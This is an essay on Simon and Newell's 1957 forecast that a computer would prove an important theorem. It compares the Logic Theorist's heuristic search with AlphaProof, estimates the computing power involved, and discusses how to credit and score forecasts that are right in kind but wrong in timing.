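Simon and Newell took the human side of the theory seriously. Simon wrote, in a passage that appears in History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, that the Logic Theorist was meant to demonstrate "heuristic search that used humanoid heuristics". He did not want to contribute to logic, and he used *Principia Mathematica* largely because he had a copy on his bookshelf. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that the speech drew heavy criticism, including from the mathematician Richard Bellman. Simon and Newell replied that they meant "think", "learn" and "create" in the same sense in which people apply the words to humans.

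Newell, Shaw and Simon made the claim most boldly in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958). They wrote that they had built their program in the firm belief that a workable one would have to use many of the processes that humans use.

### How the Logic Theorist searched

The Logic Theorist had four methods. Substitution looks for a known theorem that becomes the target when other expressions replace its variables. To prove B, detachment looks for a known theorem "A implies B" and then tries to prove A. To prove "A implies C", forward chaining looks for a known theorem "A implies B" and then tries to prove "B implies C", while backward chaining looks for a known theorem "B implies C" and then tries to prove "A implies B". All the methods except substitution work backward, replacing the target with another statement that would be enough to prove it.

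Newell and colleagues follow the program through a very short proof, of "p implies p":

1. Substitution fails, because no theorem in memory is similar enough.
2. Detachment finds "p implies (q or p)". Putting "not-p" in place of q gives "p implies (not-p or p)". The program treats "not-A or B" as another way of writing "A implies B", so this becomes "p implies (p implies p)". It would now be enough to prove p. But p stands for any statement at all, true or false, so this is a dead end.
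3. Forward chaining finds "p implies (p or p)". It would now be enough to prove "(p or p) implies p", and substitution succeeds because that is one of the axioms.

The finished proof runs in the opposite direction to the search. It starts from the two known statements and ends with "p implies p".

With dozens of theorems in memory, the program could waste a lot of time on dead ends like the one in step 2. It therefore tried substitution only in theorems that matched the target on a few simple features, such as how many different letters they had and how many places for letters there were on each side of "implies". About a tenth of the list matched. The program then compared the two expressions piece by piece to work out what to substitute, rather than guessing. For example, comparing "p implies (q or p)" with "r implies (r or r)" shows that r must replace both p and q to turn the first into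 the second.

People wrote all of the Logic Theorist's heuristics, the shortcuts it used to find proofs. The only alternative that Newell and colleagues had fully worked out was to search every possibility. They estimated that an exhaustive search would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

### AlphaProof's version of the same work

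AlphaProof, which proved three of the 2024 Olympiad problems in Lean, has counterparts to most of the Logic Theorist's parts.

| Task | Logic Theorist | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | People enter a formula of propositional logic, with a list of axioms and earlier theorems | People or a language model write a statement in Lean, which displays the available facts and open goals |
| Breaking it into subgoals | Detachment or chaining exchanges the goal for one new goal | A tactic changes the goal or splits it into several, all of which need proofs |
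| Choosing the next step | A fixed order of methods, a hand-written test of similarity, and simpler subproblems first | A trained network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain |
| Checking the result | The program makes only moves that its rules of logic allow | Lean, a separate program, rechecks the finished proof |
| Improving with practice | The program stores theorems it has proved, and has few other ways to learn | The network trains on the system's own proofs and disproofs |

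The Logic Theorist could start with the simplest of its subproblems, because they were alternatives and proving any one of them finished the job. When AlphaProof splits a goal, it starts with the part it rates hardest. This makes sense because it has to prove every part, so it helps to find out early whether the hardest one is possible. When AlphaProof chooses between alternative tactics, it too favours the one that seems to leave the least work.

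Newell and colleagues expected a person's program for doing mathematics to resemble the one that person uses to choose a chess move. AlphaProof has a similar link to chess, because its search comes from AlphaZero, which also played the game.

The big difference between the two programs is how they judge which steps are promising. The Logic Theorist's similarity test measures only the shape of a formula, and it doesn't change as the program finds more proofs. Training adjusts the 3 billion numbers in AlphaProof's network in response to millions of attempts, and nobody wrote down the rules the network follows. In the speech, Simon said that researchers knew how to program computers to learn, at least in a limited area. But the 1958 paper says that the Logic Theorist had "only a few learning mechanisms".

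Others at the time gave learning a larger role. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey Marvin Minsky of MIT completed in 1960, proposes using earlier experience to direct a search. Minsky warned that a record of past attempts would help only when the same situation came up again, so a machine would also need to recognise how a new problem resembled old ones. He also described an obstacle he called the "mesa phenomenon". On hard problems, most small changes to an attempted solution make no difference to its score, and a few make a huge one, so a program that looks for gradual improvement has little to guide it.

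A proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof, so it can't show a search whether it is getting closer to one. AlphaProof guides its search by estimating how many steps remain. The Logic Theorist's closest equivalent was its preference for simple subproblems.

Simon passed over verification in the speech, saying that "a simple algorithm could be devised for that". He was right that checking a proof is easier than finding one, but the checker still matters because it makes the learning possible. Lean can check millions of attempts without a person reading them, so AlphaProof could train on its own successful proofs.

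Human rules of thumb did not disappear entirely. Hubert and colleagues collected 791 examples of problems paired with useful variants, and used them to show Gemini how to apply George Pólya's advice on getting unstuck. Newell had learned that advice from Pólya himself. *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), an article published after Newell's death, reports that he took every class Pólya taught. The network also began by imitating steps from human-written proofs, so some of its methods must come from people. But it learned them from examples, and later training rewarded whatever led to a proof, whether or not a person would have tried it.

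### What Simon and Colton blamed

When Colton asked him about theorem provers, Simon lamented that heuristic methods had largely given way to complete ones, which he thought explained the slow progress in mathematics. A complete method is certain to find a proof eventually if one exists, but on a hard problem the number of possibilities grows so fast that the search may take far too long. Colton dates the remark to 2002, but Simon died in 2001, so they must have spoken earlier.

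Colton agreed that heuristics would be needed, but thought the criticism was a little unfair because some provers did use them. He also pointed out that provers had been used more to check hardware, software and safety-critical systems than in pure mathematics, and that such checking requires a formal and complete proof. This does not fully answer Simon, because a search that is not guaranteed to succeed can still produce a complete formal proof, as AlphaProof's does.

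The early evidence went against Simon. Wang's 1958 program used a complete method and proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's test theorems in minutes. Newell and colleagues had compared their heuristics only with exhaustive search, and Wang's algorithm beat both. It also showed that a program could prove these theorems without using human-like processes. But propositional logic is unusually easy. Most of mathematics has no method as efficient as Wang's, and there Simon's complaint has more force.

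Researchers had also given hand-written heuristics a fair test outside theorem proving. Colton lists nine programs, among them AM, Eurisko and Cyrano, that invented mathematical concepts or conjectures. Douglas Lenat described AM's work as "discovery in mathematics as heuristic search". Colton left all nine out of his main survey, which covered only programs that had added to mathematics. Most were isolated projects, and by 2002 only two were still current. They might have done better with more money and people, but their record gives little reason to think that a return to hand-written rules would have produced an important theorem.

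Colton put more weight on two other causes: mathematicians' lack of interest and the neglect of programs that form conjectures. Lack of interest does not fit the later record very well. Technology companies built the language models of the 2020s mainly for other purposes, and the models started solving open problems before most mathematicians had any use for them. Interest did matter for Mathlib, whose human contributors wrote the Lean proofs that AlphaProof first learned from.

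The neglect of conjectures explains why machines have not yet met the strict reading of "discovered". It cannot explain why the unit distance result took so long, because Erdős had posed the question in 1946. AlphaProof generates hundreds of thousands of statements for a single hard problem, but only for training. It picks promising ones partly by how closely their text resembles the original problem, which doesn't measure whether a mathematician would care about them. Hubert and colleagues regard mathematical taste as an open research question.

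### Computing power

The speed of computers is the most obvious explanation that Simon and Colton did not stress. Hubert and colleagues measured AlphaProof's training in days on one type of Google chip, and Google Cloud lists its peak speed as 918 trillion operations a second. The main stage of training took about 80,000 chip-days, which at that speed comes to

80,000 × 86,400 × 918 × 10¹² ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

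JOHNNIAC, the computer that ran the Logic Theorist, carried out about 15,000 operations a second. It would have needed

6.3 × 10²⁴ / 15,000 ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁰ seconds,

or about 13 trillion years, nearly a thousand times the age of the universe. Papert had argued that a machine a million times as powerful might succeed where those of the 1960s failed. A machine a million times as fast as JOHNNIAC would still have needed 13 million years.

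This estimate is rough. Chips rarely run at their peak speed for long, so the true number of operations is smaller, perhaps by half or more. But JOHNNIAC would probably have needed several of its simple instructions to imitate one of the chip's operations. The total also omits the computing used to translate the training problems, which was even greater. None of this could bring the estimate close to ten years.

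Giving JOHNNIAC the trained network would not have helped much either. AlphaProof solves about a third of past Olympiad problems with two minutes of search per problem on one chip. At peak speed, JOHNNIAC would have needed about 230,000 years for each search. It also could not have stored the network, because its fast memory and magnetic drums together held only 13,312 words of 40 bits. If each of the network's 3 billion numbers takes 16 bits, storing them would require about 90,000 JOHNNIACs.

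Nobody could have built AlphaProof by 1967, but Simon and Newell were not planning to. Faster computers may not have been enough to save the program they had, the Logic Theorist. Newell and colleagues noticed that the time it took rose sharply with each extra step in a proof, perhaps exponentially. With all the earlier theorems in memory, it proved \*2.12 in one step and about ten seconds. With only the axioms and one helpful theorem, it needed three steps and fifteen minutes.

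Two extra steps therefore multiplied the time by 90, or about 9.5 for each step. If that rate held, a proof of ten steps would take JOHNNIAC about 200 years. A computer a thousand times faster could manage only three more steps in the same time. One theorem is weak evidence for a growth rate, and better heuristics would have lowered the rate. Still, the calculation shows why Minsky thought "improvements in 'hardware' alone" would not be enough. He calculated that even a computer made of every particle in the galaxy could not search all of the roughly 10¹²⁰ paths through a game of chess.

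The Robbins problem is a useful check because EQP solved it without a neural network, in a search that took about eight days in 1996. If its computer performed 100 million operations a second, a round guess for a good workstation of the time, JOHNNIAC would have needed about 150 years. The fastest machines of 1967 were at least 200 times faster than JOHNNIAC and might have finished in nine months, although they would have been very short of memory. For that theorem, the main things missing were better methods and the groundwork that Winker did later. A lack of computing power explains the absence of AlphaProof much better than it explains the absence of any important machine proof.

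### Text and libraries of proofs

AlphaProof's network first trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, going over them about fifty times. In 1957 hardly any text was machine-readable. The training text would have filled 15 billion punched cards, at four characters per token and 80 characters per card.

Whether a machine needs all this text depends on the mathematics. AlphaGeometry needed no human proofs, and EQP had no training text. AlphaProof needed the text to get started, but most of its ability came later. Its results on unseen problems kept improving through the main stage of training, when it learned chiefly from its own proofs.

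The unit distance problem is the strongest case for learning from text. OpenAI's model relied on number theory that specialists in discrete geometry rarely use, including the class field towers of 1964. A person with the right training could have supplied that knowledge, but the model had absorbed it along with everything else, so nobody had to guess beforehand that it would be relevant. The 1964 work, which was the model's main tool, did not exist in 1957, so a machine taking this route would have had at most three years to use it before the deadline.

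Libraries of formal proofs provide definitions and theorems that a program can use directly. AlphaProof's training on Mathlib, a library of Lean proofs, took only about 10 chip-days, a tiny fraction of the total, but without it the network would have had to learn Lean's tactics by trial and error. Gaps in Mathlib also kept AlphaProof from being used on Olympiad geometry.

The Logic Theorist had already shown that a library of theorems can both help and hinder a program. It could not prove \*2.12 without the earlier theorems. But with all the earlier theorems in memory, it took about 45 minutes to prove \*2.48, because it explored so many dead ends. With only the axioms and one well-chosen theorem, it took 15 minutes. A larger library therefore helps most when the program can pick out the relevant theorems. The Logic Theorist's hand-written similarity test was too crude for that even with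 a few dozen theorems. Mathlib is far larger, and AlphaProof copes with it because its network has learned what tends to be useful.

Fulfilling the forecast did not require a formal library, however, since mathematicians could check OpenAI's unit distance proof by reading it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude released in November 2026 did depend on Lean, because nobody could check its 17 million lines by hand.

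### Credit when the event comes by another route

Simon and Newell held that a machine can solve hard problems only by searching selectively, and that its success depends on how well it chooses what to try. This part of their reasoning has lasted very well. In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) described intelligence without referring to human methods, saying that for a system with limited resources it consists in "making wise choices of what to do next". FunSearch and AlphaProof both fit this description. Simon and Newell's practice of working backward through subgoals has also survived, at least in AlphaProof.

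OpenAI's unit distance model is a harder case because it had no separate program to organise a search and kept no explicit list of subgoals. One could still describe its long hunt for a counterexample as heuristic search, since the model pursued what seemed promising with no guarantee of success. But in that sense the term covers almost any intelligent work on a problem, including a mathematician's, so predicting that a machine would use heuristic search carried little risk.

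The riskier claim was that people could identify human rules of thumb and write them into a program. That has not held up. Wang's 1958 program did not use them, and the successful systems of the 2020s got most of their judgement from training.

Researchers were already discussing a different kind of machine. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) describes a January 1957 report in which Frank Rosenblatt proposed building the Perceptron, a device that would learn to classify images through a network of simple elements. Its sponsors expected such devices eventually to solve problems "through inductive logic". The paper also cites a remark by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, which Dreyfus used against the early AI programs. Shannon suspected that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a computer whose "single components do not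 carry out simple, easily described functions". This describes a neural network fairly well, although today's networks run on digital hardware that Shannon would have recognised.

Rosenblatt also foresaw only part of the machine. The Perceptron had only one layer that could learn, and in 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that such a device cannot compute some very simple functions. The Perceptron also had no way to search for a proof or check one. AlphaProof combines a network descended from Rosenblatt's approach with a search and a logical checker that are closer to Simon and Newell's approach.

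Whether Simon and Newell deserve credit depends on what the credit is for. They predicted that a digital computer would discover and prove the theorem, and digital computers did the work. Rejecting the result because the program learned its heuristics would add a sixth condition that Simon never stated. People do not usually judge other forecasts this way. Deep Blue examined billions of positions per move, which no human player does, and hardly anyone thinks the chess prediction failed for that reason.

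The speech deserves about half marks for its account of how the event would happen, with credit for selective search but not for the human-like rules. The difference mattered in practice because someone who heard the speech and wanted a machine to produce the theorem would have funded more programs like the Logic Theorist, and for many years the money went roughly there. According to Chauvet, researchers who used computers to manipulate symbols had almost undisputed control of the field's funding in the 1970s and early 1980s.

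Simon and Newell's mistake about method also helps explain their mistake about timing. A ten-year deadline was plausible only if they already had the right kind of program and mainly needed to improve it. They would have had no grounds for that deadline if they had expected to need a machine that learned its own judgement from millions of attempts.

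## What a forecast right in kind but wrong in time is worth

Simon and Newell can still claim some credit, on the argument that they made a bold claim, many people doubted it, and it came true, so they must have seen something real that the doubters missed. But this argument combines two different claims. The forecast they made, with its ten-year deadline, was bold but false. Dropping the deadline makes it true, at least on the lenient reading of "discovered", but then it is much less clear that the forecast was bold.

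### How bold the claim was without a date

Small yearly chances add up faster than most people expect. If an event has probability f of happening in any one year, and each year is independent of the others, the probability that it happens within T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the example of a 1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war, which comes to 63.4 per cent over a century.

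A mild sceptic in 1957 might have given machines a 1 per cent chance of producing an important theorem in any given year. That implies a chance of just under 10 per cent by November 1967, and the sceptic would have found Simon's deadline absurd. But by May 2026, when OpenAI announced the unit distance result, the cumulative chance at the same yearly rate is about 50 per cent. The true yearly chance surely changed, since it must have been close to zero in 1960 and far higher by 2025. Still, a person could have thought eventual success quite likely without seeing anything special in the Logic Theorist.

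Many people do not compound yearly chances. Tetlock and colleagues describe forecasters who average them instead, and so give a whole century the same 1 per cent chance as a single year. Anyone who reasoned that way in 1957 would have inferred "unlikely ever" from "unlikely soon". Simon and Newell deserve credit for being right where such people were wrong.

### Bellman's advice to prophets

In *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958), Richard Bellman, the RAND mathematician who objected to Simon's talk of thinking machines, offered a "Principle of Optimism" to anyone who wanted honour as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." The longer extract in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) shows that he had just listed the subjects of Simon's four predictions, including mathematical theorems.

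The advice works because a positive prediction without a date can never be proved wrong. If a prophet predicts that a computer will someday prove an important theorem, one such theorem in any century confirms the prediction, and no number of years without one can refute it. Predicting that no computer ever will is riskier, since a single theorem would refute the prediction and nothing could confirm it.

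In *Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) took Bellman to be calling their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each charge in turn. Bellman did use the word "irresponsible", but in the passage that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, he applied it to saying, without explaining what the words meant, that machines think, learn and create.

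Bellman's joke, the Principle of Optimism, mocked predictions that had no deadline, which was a little unfair to Simon, who had given one. The joke fits much better now, because people who say that Simon was right after all have to drop his deadline.

Boehm's remark in *Fortune* that a computer might "someday" prove a brand-new theorem was safe in the same way. Simon's version was more informative because it ruled out every date after November 1967. When that deadline passed, researchers had a reason to ask whether programs like the Logic Theorist were enough, which "someday" could not have given them. But the deadline was wrong, and whether a forecast with a wrong deadline is better than one with no deadline depends on what people do with it.

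### Who doubted it, and what they doubted

The mathematicians who scoffed when Boehm asked them, and Hans Berliner, who laughed at the chess prediction, were right about the following ten years. Wang was more cautious than Simon but still expected difficult new theorems from machines. Of the critics in this history, Dreyfus came closest to saying "never".

Simon's forecast therefore compares much better with Dreyfus's than with the mild sceptic's. If Simon was 90 per cent sure of success within ten years, he had at most 10 per cent left for all later dates combined. The mild sceptic gave 40 per cent to the period from the deadline to May 2026, when the theorem arrived, and so gave at least four times as much probability as Simon to what happened.

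Simon defended his chess forecast by saying he had been off by a factor of four. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected experts' forecasts for his book *Expert Political Judgment*, often heard such defences. CXO Advisory's summary of the book lists "off on timing" with "close call" and "bad luck" among the ways experts protect the thinking behind a failed forecast. Being off on timing is sometimes a fair excuse. A geologist who predicts that a hillside will collapse, with good reasons based on its soil and slope, has not been refuted if the hillside holds for a few more winters.

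Being right in kind is a weaker excuse for a wrong date when the forecaster's reasons were about speed, as Simon's partly were. He based his predictions on recent developments and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", in the introductory sentence quoted in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*. He was badly wrong about speed, and his insight into selective search gave him no grounds for predicting a date.

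### Planning on 1967

Suppose a foundation read the speech in early 1958 and believed it. It could spend $100,000 on preparations that would be worth $200,000 on the day a machine first proved an important theorem, or invest the money at 5 per cent a year. In ten years the investment would grow to about $163,000. With a 90 per cent chance that a machine would prove such a theorem by then, the preparations would be worth $180,000 on average, so the foundation would choose the preparations.

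The theorem took 68 years. By then the investment would have grown to about $2.8 million, while the foundation would have had $200,000 from its preparations, or 7 per cent as much. The wait would also have been too long for a student who was 22 in 1958 and built a career around the arrival of machine-made theorems, since that student would have been about 90.

The foundation could have believed Simon was right about machines and still avoided the investment by allowing for the usual overconfidence of experts. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that when experts are 90 per cent confident of something, it happens about 70 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent, the preparations would have been worth only $140,000 after ten years, less than the investment.

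Some decisions do not depend on the date. The Clay Mathematics Institute set up its Millennium prizes in 2000 with no closing date. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, notes that OpenAI has no interest in collecting the prize for Navier–Stokes, and that it is unclear whether any human is eligible instead. Someone drafting the rules for a prize that might stay open for a century needed to know only that a machine might win it. For that purpose, Boehm's "someday" was as useful as Simon's ten years.

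### The case for discounting today's forecasts

Others draw the opposite lesson from 1957. They argue that because early AI forecasters were decades too optimistic, today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. In 2018 Chauvet described a version of this history, with 30-year cycles in which dramatic successes gave way to philosophical criticism and unexpected difficulties. He thought a third round of criticism was beginning. In the first days of 2019, Acquisition Talk reviewed Simon's record and judged that no researcher or manager reading it then was likely to see general AI take over their career.

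The argument works only if forecasts about AI consistently err in the same direction. Recent forecasts about mathematics have mostly predicted progress later than it came, whereas those from the 1950s predicted it too early.

| What people had to forecast | Who, and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition | AI researchers, 2016 | Even chance by about 2050 | AxiomProver proved all twelve problems in December 2025, eight within the exam time |
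| Proving theorems that top journals would publish | AI researchers, 2016 | Even chance by about 2059 | Partly achieved by 2026 |
| The same | AI researchers, 2023 | Even chance by about 2045 | Partly achieved by 2026 |
| Solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers, 2023 | Even chance by about 2050 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 |
| A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2021–22 | Under 8% and over 16% | Gold-level scores in July 2025 |
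| The same | Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | 2.3% and 8.6% | The same |

The 2016 forecasts come from a survey of 352 people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave to similar questions in the autumn of 2023. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The group's forecast is the average of smooth curves, one fitted to each person's answers.

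The 2016 question about publishable theorems required a machine to prove them "routinely and autonomously" and to generate the statements itself, which is the strict reading of "discovered". No machine clearly does that yet, so it would be wrong to score the forecasts as simple misses. The same caution applies to the later survey, which made only minor changes to the older questions.

The forecast about famous open problems is easier to judge. In 2023 the researchers gave machines an even chance of solving one within 27 years, and a machine did so after three. Even allowing for the dispute over credit, their estimate was about nine times too long, while Simon and Newell's was nearly seven times too short.

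These medians are less reliable than they look. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 17 years among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 among those who were given years and asked for probabilities. Individual forecasts also varied widely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes answers from a 2019 survey that asked researchers about proving mathematical theorems. One researcher gave an even chance within 3.5 years, and another gave an even chance within 40.

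The Olympiad forecasts for 2022 come from a tournament whose 169 participants were either experts on the subjects in question or superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy in earlier tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three standard tests. But the same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines for capturing carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

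A fixed correction therefore makes little sense. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert expected AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming that it does so this century. Multiplying that 24-year wait by seven, to correct for Simon's error, gives a date of about 2194, while dividing it by nine, to correct for the error on Millennium problems, gives the start of 2029. The record gives no basis for choosing between the two corrections.

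Discounting forecasts may still be reasonable for some kinds of task. In 2016 researchers expected that in 5.6 years a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant, and in 2023 researchers still placed this in the future. Hydrogen plants and carbon capture, like laundry, depend on equipment working cheaply in the physical world. Mathematics needs no such equipment, and a computer can check the results. Someone who discounted every AI forecast by the same amount would have been too cautious about theorems and perhaps about right on laundry.

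The superforecaster Dan Mayland recalls in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. About 20 months later, an OpenAI system solved one. Hassabis, like Simon, had an obvious interest in sounding optimistic, but dismissing his forecast for that reason would have been wrong.

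### Whether bad timing goes with bad judgement

A missed deadline is a reason to distrust the rest of a forecast if people who misjudge dates also tend to misjudge what is possible. The evidence on whether they do is thin and mixed.

In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's views on risks to humanity by 2100, so nobody can settle the disagreement over those risks by pointing to one side's better short-range record. The result also doesn't show who is right about the long range, because those questions are still open.

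Tetlock and colleagues could check forecasts over a longer period, because by 2022 the outcomes were known. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell over longer time ranges, and it fell faster for borders, where specialists had shown no advantage at short range. Short-range and long-range skill therefore went together in that study, but the samples were small, and the researchers had chosen subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance.

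Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, while long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware has been impressively steady. An important theorem is an individual breakthrough, so a forecaster might judge the general direction of progress well and still have no way to date one result.

A missed date is good evidence about a forecaster's sense of pace, but much weaker evidence about their judgement of what machines can do, because the people in this history made the two errors separately. Simon was right that a machine could do what he forecast, but he got the date wrong. Dreyfus correctly expected the 1960s to disappoint Simon, but was wrong about the limits of machines. Christiano put the chance of the Olympiad gold within four years at less than 8 per cent, but never thought it impossible.

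### The forecasts that people forget

There is a further problem with giving credit for a forecast that came true, which is that somebody had to pick it out. Suppose that twenty people in the 1950s each made a different bold prediction about technology, with no insight at all, and that each prediction had a 10 per cent chance of coming true by 2026. The chance that at least one would come true is

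1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

A historian could then find a prophet almost nine times out of ten, even though none of the twenty knew anything.

The remedy is to score a whole list that somebody fixed in advance, and Simon comes out rather well. He printed four predictions together, and the ones about chess and the theorem both came true late. A third, that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs, was at least partly right, and also late. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe how psychologists resisted the idea of thinking as computation until personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. Simon told them he found this explanation for the delay convincing. The idea then became widely accepted, though that doesn't mean most theories took the form of programs. The score should also include Simon's 1965 claim that machines would do any human job within twenty years, which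 did not come true in that time and still has not.

Forecasters can misremember their own forecasts, so a printed list is a better record. According to a review quoted by Daily Speculations, experts in Tetlock's research remembered being more certain of what happened than they had been, and some became defensive when the researchers corrected them. Simon made a similar slip in 1994 when he left "new" and "discover" out of the forecast, though he changed the predicted event rather than its probability.

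Sceptics revise the record too. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues would have treated a machine's solution to a Millennium problem as a sign that the world was about to change. He complains that people now say nobody ever doubted it, and name some new achievement that would really impress them. Like Simon, who loosened a test he had failed, these sceptics change the test after the result, in their case making it stricter once machines have passed. Either change is much harder to make when the original test is in writing.

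Popular accounts of forecasting research also tend to repeat the most striking version of its findings. The experts in Tetlock's work did better than chance, but they struggled to beat informed outsiders or simple extrapolation. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* says that many experts have difficulty beating a random guess, or a chimpanzee throwing darts, a reading that Tetlock and colleagues reject.

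### Marking possibility, date and reasoning separately

Much of the argument over the 1957 forecast comes from trying to give it a single mark. It would be more useful to give separate marks for whether the event was possible, when it would happen, and whether the forecaster's reasons were good. Simon and Newell would pass on possibility, fail on the date, and get about half marks for reasoning. Boehm would also pass on possibility, but with less credit because he risked so little.

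How much credit a correct forecast earns should depend on what other people thought. Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI safe, and Yudkowsky agreed on this before they knew the answer. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, proposed that Yudkowsky should receive one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold by 2025, which means doubling the weight of his opinion relative to Christiano's. The figure follows from their forecasts, since 16 per cent is twice 8 per cent. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain much less, because the two had given that outcome 92 and 84 per cent, and

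92 / 84 ≈ 1.1.

Several readers thought doubling was too much for a single question, and Christiano agreed that a smaller change would be reasonable, since neither of them had thought about it very carefully. He had also written that a gold medal without the hardest problems would change his mind less, though in the same direction. That happened in 2025, when the models from Google and OpenAI both failed the sixth problem. One reader still doubted whether the result met the exact terms of the bet.

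Tetlock and colleagues want rival schools of thought to make agreements like this more formally, with scorecards that encourage them to honour the result. The same approach would work for the possibility mark. Someone who had been almost certain of success by 2026 would score about one bit more than the mild sceptic, who thought it about as likely as not, and over six bits more than someone who had given it 1 per cent.

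A dated forecast needs a precisely defined event. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports median forecasts of about 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. But the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Mayland noticed this and gave 2 per cent for 2027 and 40 per cent for 2030. His 2 per cent will score almost perfectly, even though a machine solved a Millennium problem in 2026. Forecasters can avoid this mismatch by giving separate dates for the result and its official acceptance.

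Even careful questions can go without a clear answer. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked at 111 questions from a set of AI forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of them had a clear answer. Some of the rest were not yet due, but a fair record still has to include them.

A forecast also needs to state its tail, meaning the probability of much later dates, which a single year or a single probability for one deadline leaves out. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asked for probabilities across the whole range of dates. The AI must work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. In one set of answers from 17 forecasters, the median was December 2035, with a 26.5 per cent probability of a date before 2030 and 7.3 per cent of a date after January 2070. Simon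 and Newell didn't state a tail, so anyone scoring their forecast has to guess it.

The last figure combines forecasters who expect the proof in 2090 with those who think it will never come, and these are different opinions about what machines can do. A better forecast would give separate probabilities for "later than 2070" and "never", and the reasons for each. Simon could have added one sentence in Pittsburgh saying how likely he thought it was that the theorem would take more than fifty years, and how likely that it would never come.
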